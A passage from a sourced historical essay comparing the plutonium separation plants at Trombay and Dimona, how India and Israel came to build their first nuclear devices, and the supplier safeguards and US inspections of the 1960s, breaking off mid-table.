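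Bidwai, a critic of India's nuclear establishment, cited a study by Arjun Makhijani of five plants in five countries. Four had closed within a few years, and none had used more than 35 percent of its capacity, although economic calculations generally assumed 80 percent. These were commercial plants handling power-station fuel, which is more radioactive than fuel removed early from a reactor for weapons. A weapons programme can also accept costs that would ruin a business. Still, some of these plants belonged to countries with far more nuclear experience than India or Israel had in 1960.

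Experience with a reactor helps only a little in building a separation plant, which is a chemical plant with its own problems of corrosion, blockage and contamination. A state that cannot build one has to store its used fuel or send it abroad, where a foreign government would control the plutonium. Stored fuel loses almost no plutonium-239 if the plant is late, because the isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

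### When the Trombay plant started

India decided to build a plutonium separation plant before it had made any plutonium. The Department of Atomic Energy's official history, *The Tricolours of Nuclear India* (2005), dates the formal order for the plant to 31 December 1958, when CIRUS was still under construction. The department's reason was economic. India had little uranium but plenty of thorium, and it planned to use plutonium from its first power reactors to fuel a second generation.

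Bhabha also had political reasons. In a letter to Nehru dated 2 September 1960, he argued that India should make the plutonium itself and use it only for peaceful purposes, because this would raise India's prestige abroad and show the world its "technical ability to produce bombs if we wished to".

Sources disagree about whether the plant, also known as Phoenix, started in 1964 or 1965. Frontline's *Towards nuclear self-reliance* (2014) says India commissioned it on 18 August 1964, and AERB, India's nuclear safety regulator, also gives 1964. BARC's *Reprocessing and Waste Management* (2022), a newsletter from the research centre that runs the plant, gives 1965.

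The official history explains most of the difference by dating the plant's first handling of radioactive fuel to August 1964 and its first button of plutonium metal to August 1965. Test runs had begun earlier, since *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development* (Hughes, 1964), an American intelligence memorandum dated 14 May, mentions that India had recently announced the start-up. August 1964 is the best date for the start of the plant, but the date that matters for a bomb is August 1965, because a device needs plutonium metal.

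Design of the plant lasted from 1959 to 1961, and construction followed. Five years and eight months passed between the order and the first radioactive fuel. CIRUS did not reach full power until 1963, so the plant was ready about a year after the reactor began producing plutonium at its intended rate.

### How Indian was it?

The Department of Atomic Energy says its staff designed the plant "literally from first principles of chemistry and chemical engineering". In its account, the engineers were young graduates of the atomic energy training school who knew the subject only from coursework. They ran experiments to check the design data. Indian industry had never made equipment to the necessary standard, so the department made it in its own workshops and had to learn how to weld stainless steel and pour concrete for the radioactive cells.

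The history names no foreign firm, but it says the team had little detailed information "except for the Brussels conference papers", so the engineers were working from published foreign research. They chose PUREX, which other countries were already using and which is still the standard separation process. BARC's newsletter, written by the same organisation's successors, says reprocessing was already "a relatively mature process" when India took it up. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the engineers worked from first principles. They may have had to work out the sizes of tanks and pipes themselves, but they already had a method that was known to work.

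Some histories written outside India say that Vitro International, an American engineering company, prepared construction drawings for the plant. If so, the department's account leaves out an important contribution. The two versions are compatible if Vitro drew the building and its layout while Indian staff worked out the process, made the equipment and got the plant running. If Vitro's work included the detailed process design, the phrase "from first principles" is wrong. The department's history of Apsara, India's first reactor, also credits Indians with a design that began as a set of British drawings.

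The evidence for Indian construction is stronger. In a passage about a later plant at Kalpakkam, the same history says that the department's own personnel built the earlier plants entirely, and that Kalpakkam was the first for which it brought in Indian companies. The passage is meant to praise the newer plant, so there was no need to exaggerate the department's role in building the older one. India also began a training programme in 1963, during construction, and the recruits went on to operate the later plants.

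*India's Atomic Energy Programme*, an article in the IAEA's bulletin, says that India had "consciously avoided softer options" in favour of self-reliance. That description fits the separation plant much better than it fits CIRUS, for which Canada provided the design, the main equipment and about half the money. Indians built and ran the plant using a chemical process developed abroad and probably some foreign drawings, and no foreign government or company could have stopped them by withdrawing.

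American intelligence recognized the plant's significance at once. Hughes, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, called it the "first deliberate decision in the series leading to a nuclear weapon", meaning the decision to have weapon-grade plutonium, or at least the means to make it, free from safeguards. But he did not claim that India had decided to build a bomb. According to The Hindu, he accepted in the same memorandum that India's leaders might have had nationalistic motives for building the plant, which is close to what Bhabha had told Nehru.

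### Breakdowns and rebuilding

According to Bidwai, the plant was badly contaminated within months, and workers had to clean it by hand, risking radiation exposure and plutonium poisoning. He says the department hastily designed and commissioned it, without clearance from its own safety committee, and closed it after ten years of "fitful and inefficient working".

The official history acknowledges "significant difficulties" in the early days but says none of them harmed workers or the environment. It also says that India had no nuclear regulator at the time, so A. K. Ganguly, the official in charge of safety, discussed each problem with the engineers and gave his clearance on the spot. This is consistent with Bidwai's claim that the committee never approved the plant. The two accounts differ mainly on whether anybody was hurt, and neither includes exposure records.

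Bidwai dates the plant's closure to about 1974, the year of India's test. The department says it had to replace equipment worn out by years of corrosive chemicals, and that it enlarged the plant at the same time. Staff flushed the pipes and vessels, waited for radiation to fall far enough for people to enter in protective clothing, dismantled the equipment, and scrubbed or covered the remaining hot spots. They kept most of the shielded cells and fitted new equipment inside them. The department says nobody had refurbished a separation plant before.

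Bidwai wrote that the department had in effect scrapped the plant and called the result an extension. The department did scrap the equipment, but it kept the cells. The department dates the restart to 1983, although Bidwai, writing that November, thought the new plant was still under construction. The enlarged plant could process 100 tonnes of fuel a year, and it was still operating in 2022.

India applied what it had learned at Trombay to a second plant, at Tarapur, which it commissioned in 1975 to process fuel from power stations. The plant started about five years late. The department lists a series of improvements there, but Bidwai, citing unnamed engineers in the department, says very little of the Trombay experience went into the design and the new plant inherited most of the old one's defects. Whichever account is right, India's engineers had designed, run, decontaminated and rebuilt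 a separation plant by the early 1980s, which very few countries had done.

### A second Marcoule in the Negev

Israel bought its plutonium extraction plant from Saint-Gobain, an old French manufacturer of glass and chemicals that had just built France's own at Marcoule. Finkelstein, the former official of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), told Cohen that Saint-Gobain worked at Marcoule under the CEA's orders, with a CEA engineer, Robert Galley, in charge.

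Goldschmidt, his superior there, described the Dimona plant to Cohen as in effect a duplicate of Marcoule's, though he thought Saint-Gobain might have made some changes based on its experience at Marcoule. The French code-named the Israeli reactor Amazon and the plutonium plant Balzac.

Israel therefore bought a design that French engineers had already used to build a working plant, and hired the same builders. The French government approved the plant at the start. *September 30, 1957*, an account of the backdated agreement, says the letter signed by the outgoing prime minister covered a reprocessing facility as well as the reactor. Finkelstein had never seen the contract, but he did not believe anyone could have built the plant without official approval.

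Finkelstein also said that Galley had told Péan about the Israeli plant for Péan's book on the French sale. Galley knew the Marcoule plant as well as anyone, but Finkelstein guessed that he had played a very limited part in the Israeli one. So the most detailed published account of the Israeli plant's origins may depend on a man who was not closely involved in building it. Goldschmidt's confirmation carries more weight because he helped negotiate the agreement, although he no longer ran the CEA's chemistry by then.

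### What the French finished

The plant was incomplete when de Gaulle ended official French help in 1960, two years after Israel broke ground at Dimona. When Cohen suggested to Goldschmidt that Saint-Gobain had been free to complete its contracts, Goldschmidt answered, "If you want, yes, but no deliveries were allowed." Finkelstein thought the firm had probably finished some of its contracts.

Neither man saw the work. Goldschmidt visited Dimona in 1963, but his hosts did not show him the underground plant, and he doubted whether even the French engineers who built it had seen it finished. Israel had to find or make the missing equipment if Goldschmidt is right about the deliveries, but Saint-Gobain probably supplied most of the equipment if Peres's biographer is right that the firm could fulfil its contracts. Either way, Israel kept the French drawings, and French staff may have stayed on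 under Israeli contracts, as they did at the reactor.

French diplomats denied any part in the plant. A few days before Charles Lucet, the foreign ministry's political director, accompanied de Gaulle to Washington, Goldschmidt recalled telling him everything France had done for Israel. At a banquet there, John McCone, who was then or later became head of the CIA, remarked that France was building a plutonium factory in Israel. Lucet replied that France was building only a reactor, and McCone turned his back on him for the rest of dinner. Goldschmidt was unsure of the date but thought it was perhaps 1962. By then Lucet's answer matched French policy, but he knew it left out half of what France had agreed to.

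France's treatment of Pakistan shows that a supplier's withdrawal can do more damage. In the 1970s France agreed to sell Pakistan a separation plant, then cancelled the deal under American pressure. According to Finkelstein, Pakistan had received most of the blueprints and equipment by then, but it still made its first bombs from enriched uranium. Israel completed its plant after a similar break with France. Its own reactor was coming into operation, it kept visiting American inspectors away from the underground plant, and by most accounts its French suppliers were more willing than their government to keep helping.

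The Wisconsin Project names St. Gobain Techniques as the supplier of the separation plant and dates the first trial runs to late 1965, about eight years after the agreement and five after the official break. The reactor had started nearly two years earlier, so for a time the separation plant was delaying Israel's first plutonium.

### Imports compared

| | Trombay, India | Dimona, Israel |
| --- | --- | --- |
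| Formal go-ahead | December 1958 | October 1957 |
| Chemistry | Published abroad | French, with paid know-how |
| Design | Indian, possibly with American drawings | French, based on Marcoule |
| Construction | Indian | French firm, then uncertain |
| First operation | August 1964 (radioactive fuel) | Late 1965 (trial runs) |
| Fuel the plant could process per year | 30 tonnes | About 50 tonnes by the late 1970s |
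| Early fuel discharge from the reactor per year | 6 to 9 tonnes | About 27 tonnes |

Israel imported far more than India at this stage but got its plant later, partly because it had to dig a deep hole in the desert and keep it secret, and partly because France withdrew. India built above ground, next to a large city, and announced the start-up.

Israel's plant seems to have worked better. According to Vanunu, it ran day and night for about eight months a year in the late 1970s and 1980s, when Trombay's was shut for rebuilding. Buying a tested design may explain some of the difference. But the comparison is unfair to India, because outsiders know almost nothing about Dimona's first ten years. No Israeli journalist could have written an article like Bidwai's, and Vanunu arrived more than ten years after the trial runs, too late to see any early breakdowns.

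### Plant capacity and reactor output

The Trombay plant was much larger than CIRUS required. It could nominally process 30 tonnes of fuel a year, while CIRUS probably discharged 6 to 9 tonnes. At the burn-up outsiders assume, the reactor would have discharged only about 15 tonnes even if it had run at full power all year.

American intelligence thought the margin was even wider. In early 1964, Denney told the secretary of state in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research* that the plant could process an entire CIRUS fuel load in about a month. He also reported, citing the plant's director, that India was changing the load every six months. That was unusually often for a research reactor, and at full power that schedule would yield weapon-grade plutonium.

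Denney's figure of one month is hard to reconcile with a capacity of 30 tonnes a year, or 2.5 tonnes a month. Dimona, a reactor of about the same power as CIRUS, held nearly 9 tonnes of uranium. If CIRUS held a similar amount, a full load would have taken more than three months to process. Either the Americans overrated the plant or the operators were changing only part of the fuel at a time. But two full loads a year would have used only 60 percent of the capacity, so Denney's conclusion that the plant could keep up with the reactor is sound.

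This surplus allowed India to collect enough plutonium for a test despite the breakdowns. By 1972 India had separated at least the 22 kg it put into PURNIMA, its experimental plutonium reactor. That took roughly 24 to 29 tonnes of fuel, less than a year's work at the nominal rate. Bidwai says that Indian plants typically lost over 20 percent of the fissile material, which would raise the fuel needed to 30 to 37 tonnes. Spread over the seven years after the first metal, this is about a sixth of the plant's capacity. Ramana found that India keeps the performance records of both the plant and CIRUS secret, so nobody outside the programme can say how much more fuel the plant processed.

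The closure had a larger effect on India's later plutonium supply. CIRUS kept making 4 to 7 kg of plutonium a year, and over nine years some 40 to 64 kg would have accumulated in used fuel that Trombay could not process. The department had designed the Tarapur plant for power-station fuel with a different cladding, so it may not have been able to take the CIRUS fuel. India's usable stock may therefore have grown very little between its test and 1983, however well the reactor ran. The enlargement to 100 tonnes makes sense given Dhruva, the 100-megawatt reactor that started in 1985. At 65 percent of capacity and a burn-up of 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne, Dhruva would discharge about 24 tonnes of fuel a year. Together with the fuel from CIRUS, that would have slightly exceeded the original plant's capacity.

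The same comparison is impossible at Dimona for Vanunu's time, because outsiders calculated the reactor's fuel use from the plant's flow rate. It is possible for the early years, when the original reactor discharged about 27 tonnes a year, half of what the plant later handled. So either Israel enlarged the plant in the 1970s, when it raised the reactor's power, or the plant had spare capacity from the start. Spare capacity is quite possible, since the plant was a copy of the one at Marcoule, which served reactors many times as powerful as Dimona's.

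By the end of 1965 Dimona would have produced about 20 kg of plutonium, most of it in fuel already removed from the reactor. The two or three devices of 1967 needed 10 to 18 kg, which meant dissolving 26 to 46 tonnes of fuel. At the rate Vanunu later described, this would have taken four to seven of the roughly eighteen months Israel had.

The Wisconsin Project says only that Israel had extracted enough plutonium for one bomb by 1968. At Vanunu's rate, processing that much took about two months, so the plant would have been idle or broken for most of its first two years. Trombay's record shows that this can happen. But Israel faced a crisis in 1967 and had plenty of used fuel waiting, and the plant could have met the earlier date by running at less than half its later speed.

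## From plutonium to a weapon

India's separation plant received its first radioactive fuel in August 1964, but India did not explode a nuclear device until May 1974. Israel's plant began trial runs in late 1965, and by the usual account Israel had assembled two or three crude devices about eighteen months later. Both countries did most of the weapon work at home, although France may have given Israel some of the knowledge it needed.

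### The American judgement of May 1964

In May 1964 Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, told the secretary of state that India could now begin developing nuclear weapons if it chose to. He based this partly on the fuel changes at CIRUS every six months, which suited the production of weapon-grade plutonium, though he acknowledged that staff training or some other technical reason might explain them.

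Hughes could find no civilian need for the separation plant. He expected that India would have no power reactors burning plutonium before the end of the decade and that the United States would reprocess the fuel from the American-built power station at Tarapur. Laboratories could cheaply buy the small amounts of plutonium they needed for research. India's atomic energy department said it wanted plutonium for a later generation of reactors, but Hughes was right about the timing, since India did not fuel a reactor with plutonium until 1972.

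Hughes also reported no direct evidence of a weapons programme, and he thought one would have left traces. India's draft defence plan included the equivalent of about $300 million for research over five years, but American analysts had identified no weapons laboratory. They had not seen Indian scientists publish on the relevant electronics and instruments, or show an interest in weapons when meeting foreign colleagues at conferences. Hughes concluded that India had probably not decided to build a bomb.

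He may have missed a small, secret effort. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001), Bhabha had set up a group in January 1962 to study physics that weapon designers would need, and its members gave their papers only to him. This work was still far from a weapons programme.

### Bhabha's estimates

Nehru died two weeks after Hughes wrote his memorandum. The new prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed nuclear weapons on moral grounds and because India was poor. On 16 October 1964 China, which had defeated India in a border war two years earlier, tested its first nuclear weapon. Eight days later Bhabha said on All-India Radio that fifty atomic bombs would cost under 100 million rupees, or about $21 million.

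Bhabha took his costs from Plowshare, an American programme to use nuclear explosions for mining and digging harbours. The American figures covered only the extra cost of making one more device in a weapons industry that had already cost tens of billions of dollars. China had spent over $4 billion on its programme by 1964, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Sarkar reports that in January 1965 Bhabha privately told Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, that he could make and test one crude device for about $10 million. On the radio he had implied about $420,000 per device, and his listeners had no way of knowing how much more the first one would cost.

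Bhabha's estimates of how long it would take to build a weapon were steadier. In February 1961 he guessed about two years, and in October 1964 he said eighteen months from the decision. In February 1965 he told George Ball, an American under-secretary of state, that India could do it in eighteen months by going all out, or in six months, a year sooner, with an American blueprint. Bhabha was hoping for American help and had a motive to suggest that India would build a weapon without it, but American intelligence had given a similar range of one to three years.

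He was also short of plutonium. In April 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Bhabha had asked whether the Americans could supply "a moderate amount" for research. Trombay did not make its first plutonium metal until that August.

### Shastri's limited approval

China's test divided the governing Congress party. At a party meeting in early November 1964, most speakers in the foreign policy debate wanted India to make atom bombs, but the party adopted a resolution supporting only peaceful uses of nuclear energy. On 27 November the Jana Sangh, a right-wing opposition party, proposed in parliament that India make nuclear weapons. K. A. Nambiar, a communist member who had visited Trombay, replied that India was making only a few kilograms of plutonium, enough for two of the smallest bombs, while going into debt to import food.

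Shastri won the vote, but he told parliament that he agreed with Bhabha about developing nuclear devices for peaceful purposes. The CIA saw this as a compromise that let opponents of the bomb say India's policy had not changed and supporters feel the coming year would not be lost. A device for digging a harbour differs very little from a bomb, as Bhabha had said publicly.

In April 1965 Shastri formally approved the work, and Bhabha set up a design group, the Study of Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes, under the physicist Raja Ramanna. India fought a war with Pakistan that year, and China threatened to join on Pakistan's side. According to Homi Sethna, who later ran India's atomic energy commission, Shastri told Bhabha during the war to continue development but not to test without the cabinet's permission.

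Almost all of this depended on an unwritten understanding between Shastri and Bhabha. Shastri died of a heart attack on 11 January 1966, hours after signing a peace agreement with Pakistan. Bhabha was killed on 24 January when his plane hit Mont Blanc.

### Sarabhai stops the work

Indira Gandhi, Nehru's daughter, became prime minister on the day Bhabha died. She chose Vikram Sarabhai, a physicist who led India's space programme, to succeed him. In June 1966 Sarabhai stopped the design group's work and confiscated its papers, possibly without consulting her.

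Sarabhai seems to have objected mainly to a bomb without the aircraft, missiles and warning systems that would make it useful, and he thought India could not afford those systems. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes him as a pacifist, but the conversations that Sarkar quotes suggest a more complicated view. In the same month that he stopped the work, he told visiting American scientists that India could not sign away its right to defend itself, and wondered aloud about blocking the Himalayan passes with radioactive waste. In January 1967 he insisted to Seaborg that the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty should not forbid peaceful nuclear explosions.

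India also had reason not to provoke the United States. In June 1966, after a drought, it devalued the rupee by more than a third, and President Johnson was approving food shipments only a month at a time. Sarkar does not link this to Sarabhai's order, and India could hardly have carried out an explosion soon enough to matter that summer, but it was still a bad time to start a damaging dispute with Washington.

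Trombay could still make plutonium suitable for weapons. In June 1968, Canadian inspectors found data there showing that fuel had been in CIRUS so briefly that its plutonium was weapon-grade, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. Sarabhai then ran both the reactor and the separation plant. Scientists at Trombay had resumed work on a nuclear explosive in late 1967 and continued until the test. It is unclear whether Gandhi's government had changed its policy by then, or how much Sarabhai knew.

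### PURNIMA and the order to test

The next large step was PURNIMA, the small experimental reactor that used 22 kg of plutonium. Its designer, P. K. Iyengar, had seen a plutonium-fuelled reactor at Dubna in the Soviet Union. India approved the project in January 1969 and began construction that March. India's Department of Atomic Energy presents PURNIMA as a logical step towards power reactors fuelled with plutonium. The reactor also let physicists measure how plutonium behaves in a chain reaction driven by fast neutrons, the kind that a bomb uses. It started up in 1972 and for a time kept most of India's separated plutonium out of weapons.

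Sarabhai died in December 1971, and Sethna, who supported a test, took over. That same month India had defeated Pakistan in a war that created Bangladesh, during which the United States sent a naval force towards the Bay of Bengal. By the usual account, Gandhi gave the scientists oral permission to build and test a device when she visited Trombay in September 1972. She consulted very few people, and historians have had to rely largely on the participants' memories.

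A State Department assessment, *Possibility of an Indian Nuclear Test* (Cline, 1972), reviewed India's nuclear facilities and their capacity to make weapon-grade plutonium. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, it also predicted that India could prepare an underground test without American intelligence noticing. The same account quotes an official inquiry after the test, which found that intelligence reporting on the subject had declined over the previous twenty months. The decline therefore began in about September 1972, when Gandhi is supposed to have given her permission.

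On 18 May 1974 India exploded its device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. Indian officials claimed a yield of 10 to 15 kilotons, equal to 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, summarises an analysis written eleven days later by Milo Nordyke of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. Nordyke accepted the Indian figures and judged from the crater that the explosion had taken place in hard, dry rock, of a kind that engineers might want to excavate. This was consistent with India's claim that the explosion was peaceful, but also with a weapon test. Abraham and Ramana argue that India's atomic energy officials borrowed the word "peaceful" from American and Soviet weapons laboratories, partly because the plutonium came from CIRUS.

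### Shortage or politics?

The Nuclear Weapon Archive provides the best evidence that a shortage of plutonium delayed India's test. It reports that the Trombay plant had an explosion in its first months and ran for years at a fraction of its capacity, and that India did not have enough separated plutonium for a single device until about 1969.

The site cites no document for that date, but the date fits what is known about PURNIMA. If India had about 5 or 6 kg of plutonium in 1969 and at least 22 kg by 1972, the plant must have extracted about 16 kg in three years, which was well within its capacity. CIRUS had made enough plutonium to supply the plant. At the International Panel on Fissile Materials' rates, the reactor had produced roughly 25 to 40 kg by the end of 1968, most of which would still have been in used fuel.

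If the 1969 date is right, India could not have tested a device in the first five years after the plant opened, whatever its leaders wanted. However, no one approved a design group until April 1965, and Sarabhai's order stopped the work from June 1966 to late 1967, so extra plutonium in 1966 would probably have stayed in storage.

A shortage of plutonium explains much less after 1969. India chose to put its plutonium into PURNIMA when it could have built a device instead. The scientists had lost well over a year's work and their papers, so they may still have needed time to finish their design, and no public evidence shows how far they had got by 1970. But once Gandhi approved the test, they were ready in about twenty months, close to the eighteen that Bhabha had promised.

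An American estimate of October 1963, which Sarkar quotes, predicted that India could have a device by 1969 or 1970 if it decided in 1964 to build one. The slow separation plant makes that look about right. Political hesitation therefore probably delayed the test by about four or five years, and trouble at the separation plant accounts for most of the remaining delay.

### French know-how

If France shared its knowledge of weapons with Israel, as well as building a reactor and a separation plant, that might have saved Israel time. French scientists who had worked on the wartime atomic project in Canada had promised to keep its secrets. In October 1986, a week after publishing Vanunu's account of Dimona, the *Sunday Times* quoted Perrin, the former French high commissioner for atomic energy, as saying that France thought it could pass those secrets to Israel if Israel also kept them to itself.

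Finkelstein told Cohen that the deal was more limited, covering a reactor and a separation plant. Perrin was in a better position to know because he had personally approved the 1957 agreement. Finkelstein knew only some of what happened, so his account does not rule out private exchanges between weapon scientists.

Still, Perrin's statement may mean less than it seems. The wartime laboratory in Canada had worked mainly on heavy-water reactors and the chemistry of plutonium, and France was already selling both to Israel. France also had no tested bomb design to share in 1957. French scientists could have shared calculations and unfinished ideas, but there is no public evidence of what they passed on. If Bhabha was right that a complete blueprint would save only a year, this help probably saved Israel less.

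### Israel's weapon developers

The Israeli defence ministry and RAFAEL, the state's weapons development organisation, were responsible for the device itself, according to *The Wilson Institute Reveals how Israel Developed its First Nuclear Device* (Dombe, 2017). The most detailed first-hand account comes from Yitzhak Ya'akov, an engineer who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and took over the army's weapons research department in 1963. The Wilson Center's *Yitzhak "Ya’tza" Ya’akov* describes him as the senior link between the army and the civilian organisations, including the nuclear project.

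In 1999 Ya'akov discussed this work with Avner Cohen, the historian who had interviewed Finkelstein, and the transcript appeared in 2017, after Ya'akov's death. In *Interview with Yitzhak 'Ya’tza' Ya’akov by Avner Cohen* (Cohen, 1999), Ya'akov said the work from 1965 to 1967 was "not a crash project". His department planned five to ten years ahead without committing to dates, because estimates of time and cost were always badly wrong.

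Most of the work went into what Ya'akov called a device, meant for an experiment. A committee discussed missile warheads, but nobody had started work on a bomb that an aircraft could drop. Ya'akov said that until 1967 no one had thought Israel was close to using nuclear weapons.

Ya'akov saw the project from the army's side. The nuclear administration took its orders from the prime minister, and RAFAEL from the deputy defence minister, so other people may have been in more of a hurry than he knew. He was also recalling events 32 years later. He first dated his return to Israel during the 1967 crisis to 29 May, then changed it to mid-May when Cohen pointed out that the later date did not fit with other events.

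### The devices of 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai desert, and many Israelis feared their country would not survive. Ya'akov was in California, visiting the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, where analysts were playing a war game in which Israel dropped a nuclear bomb on the Arab armies. He received a message calling him home. A general told him to prepare everything he had, and he learned that the device was far enough along for a test explosion.

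Ya'akov drafted a plan, known as Operation Samson, to explode the device on a hilltop near Abu Ageila in eastern Sinai. Two French-built helicopters would carry the device and a small group of soldiers there by night. The prime minister could order the explosion if the Egyptian army broke through into Israel or Egypt used missiles. Ya'akov said the aim was to shock Egypt into stopping or force the great powers to intervene, not to kill as many Egyptians as possible. Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff, signed the order without saying much. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning of the war and never used the plan.

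Israel assembled two or three rudimentary nuclear explosives that May in a crash effort, according to *Israel's Secret Plan to Nuke the Egyptian Desert* (2017), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Cohen worked. Ya'akov's evidence for this is weaker. When Cohen told him that people had been working round the clock before his return, Ya'akov answered only "maybe". But he said that he went to RAFAEL with the commander of the chosen army unit to see the device.

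Other writers are more sceptical. The Jerusalem Post's *Flouting the nuclear taboo* says that the idea of a Sinai explosion lasted only about 24 hours and never became feasible. Cohen himself was cautious in an interview for Ynet's *Israeli researcher refutes NYT report that Israel had nuclear bomb in '67*. He said that Ya'akov had not been sure the device would work, and seemed to agree that Israel still had a long way to go.

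Much of this disagreement is about whether the device counted as a bomb and about the plan, which could have been hopeless even if the device existed. Cohen has since found a second witness, Geisler, who recalled guarding the nuclear core at the time, according to The Times of Israel's *'I'd stand in this small room, stare at the object with awe'*. The same article notes that not all scholars of the war accept Cohen's view. The two witnesses' accounts make it likely that Israel had at least one device in May 1967 and enough plutonium for a core. They cannot show that the device would have exploded as intended, because Israel had not tested one.

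### What set the pace

Plutonium supply probably limited how fast Israel could build a weapon until at least early 1966, because the separation plant had only just begun trial runs. Richelson dates Israel's nuclear status to 1966, which is possible if the plant worked well from the start. If it ran as badly as India's did at first, Israel may have obtained the plutonium only shortly before the crisis.

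It is hard to tell whether weaponisation caused further delay. Ya'akov's developers had no deadline, so Israel could have had plutonium for up to a year before anyone tried to assemble a usable device. The speed of the work in May 1967 suggests the developers had already finished most of the parts. A country in a greater hurry might have had its first device in 1966, but not much earlier, because the plutonium was not ready.

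After CIRUS was running, India's separation plant also held the country back until about 1969. From then on, progress depended on the government. India had enough separated plutonium for several bombs by 1972, but its scientists could not test a device until Gandhi told them to.

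## Peaceful-use promises, inspections and cut-offs

Canada, the United States, France and Norway obtained promises that what they supplied would be used peacefully. Once the reactors were running, the suppliers protested, asked to inspect and stopped selling, but India and Israel still used their plutonium in nuclear devices.

### What India had promised

India's 1956 agreement with Canada limited CIRUS to peaceful purposes. India also pledged to the United States that it would use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", according to Schneider's cable of May 1974. Neither phrase settled whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful.

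Battle's *India and Pakistan* describes a paper that an American atomic energy commissioner sent to the State Department in November 1964, a month after China's first nuclear test. The paper proposed joint projects to raise India's scientific prestige, including work on civil nuclear explosions under the Plowshare program, in the hope that India would then not want a bomb.

Washington had changed its mind by October 1970, when the State Department told India in a diplomatic note that the United States would not regard using plutonium from CIRUS in explosives, for any purpose, as peaceful use. The department also argued that nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapon test. At about the same time India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production. According to the Wilson Center, this led Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, to warn India not to use Canadian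 plutonium in any kind of nuclear device.

India did not accept the American interpretation. The 1970 note recorded only one side's view of an agreement made fourteen years earlier, and the American interest in Plowshare gave India a reasonable legal argument. But India could not claim surprise, because both suppliers had told it their views more than two years before the test. Schneider considered the test a problem under the agreement but did not accuse India of lying. He wrote, "We find no dissimulation here," and noted that Indira Gandhi had publicly said that India was studying peaceful explosions.

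In early 1972 the Canadian official J. L. Gray, who had recently visited India's atomic energy chiefs, told American diplomats that there was "no chance" of an Indian test while Gandhi and Sethna were in charge. He thought preparations would take three or four years, but Canada's nuclear regulators thought India could produce a device within a year. They also believed India could easily divert enough material for a first device and record it as scrap or processing losses. Accounting might therefore have missed such a diversion even if Canada had insisted on stricter inspection.

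The US embassy in New Delhi reported in January 1972 that it could see nothing the United States or anyone else could do to influence India's atomic policy. Diplomats in Ottawa thought that pressure on India would make a nuclear test more likely.

### How the Americans found Dimona

In late July 1960 an employee of the American company that had installed Israel's small research reactor told US diplomats in Tel Aviv that Frenchmen were building a much larger one, a 60-megawatt nuclear power station near Beersheba. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. The CIA drew up questions for the embassies, including whether Israel was building a separation plant, but the request went out with only routine priority.

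Israeli officials gave several explanations for the construction site in the Negev. Addy Cohen, a treasury official, was showing the American ambassador the area by helicopter that September when someone asked about the site. He said it was a textile plant. Decades later he said he had improvised the answer, though there really was a textile plant nearby. According to Avner Cohen and William Burr, other officials described the site as a centre for metallurgical research, a weather installation or part of a new university.

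In November Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, returned from a visit to Israel's laboratories and told American officials that Israel was building a reactor far too large for training. His hosts had called the site an agricultural station, but he had learned that one institute expected to work with plutonium by the gram. The Americans had missed an earlier clue. In April 1958 Bergmann, the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, had mentioned plans for an "experimental reactor" to an American diplomat, and intelligence analysts assumed he meant the small American one. An official inquiry concluded in January 1961 that Washington could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier.

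In a report of 2 December 1960, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee said that Israel's Dimona project included a plutonium separation plant. The report stayed secret for more than sixty years and appears in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *We Are Not a Satellite of America* (2024). Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call it the only known American intelligence report to state unequivocally that the project included such a plant. Later estimates treated the plant as something Israel had not yet decided on.

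Nobody has explained how the finding disappeared. It had reached senior officials by 19 December, when John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told President Eisenhower that his staff believed there was a separation plant at the site. Eisenhower's science adviser had doubts. McCone later ran the CIA, which under him reported that Dimona had no such plant. The committee did not say how it reached its conclusion, so later analysts may have taken it for a guess. Cohen and Burr suggest that officials may have restricted the evidence to very few people.

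### The plutonium that was to go back to France

A separation plant would have been much less worrying if the used fuel was leaving Israel. In January 1961 the French government assured the Americans that all of Dimona's plutonium would return to France, that the reactor was for peaceful use only and that French inspectors would visit. The State Department passed these assurances to Congress without mentioning a separation plant.

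Ben-Gurion was more careful. That month he told the American ambassador that, "as far as we know", France had made the return of the plutonium a condition of selling the uranium. He said Israel had no plans to make nuclear weapons, but he refused IAEA inspection "until all reactors are treated as equals", which in effect meant until the great powers accepted inspectors too.

On 30 May 1961 Ben-Gurion met President Kennedy in New York. According to the Israeli record, he said that in three or four years Israel would have a pilot plant for plutonium separation, which a power reactor would need anyway. The American note-taker thought he had heard something similar, but Ben-Gurion was speaking fast and in a low voice, and the final American record left out the pilot plant. Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* points out that the plan for a pilot plant contradicted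 what he had said in January. Israel would have no use for a separation plant if it was sending all the fuel to France.

Israel never sent any spent fuel back to France. It repeatedly told American visitors that it would, which supported the cover story by explaining why Dimona did not need a separation plant.

### The American visits

Eisenhower's officials had asked for a visit to Dimona, and Kennedy made one a condition of normal relations with Israel. Cohen and Burr count eight American visits between 1961 and 1969. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) counts nine teams. The six visits before the 1967 war were:

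| Date | Visitors | Time at Dimona | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 May 1961 | Ulysses Staebler and Jesse Croach | A guided visit during construction | Peaceful, nothing concealed |
| 26 September 1962 | Two American atomic energy scientists | About 45 minutes | A research reactor |
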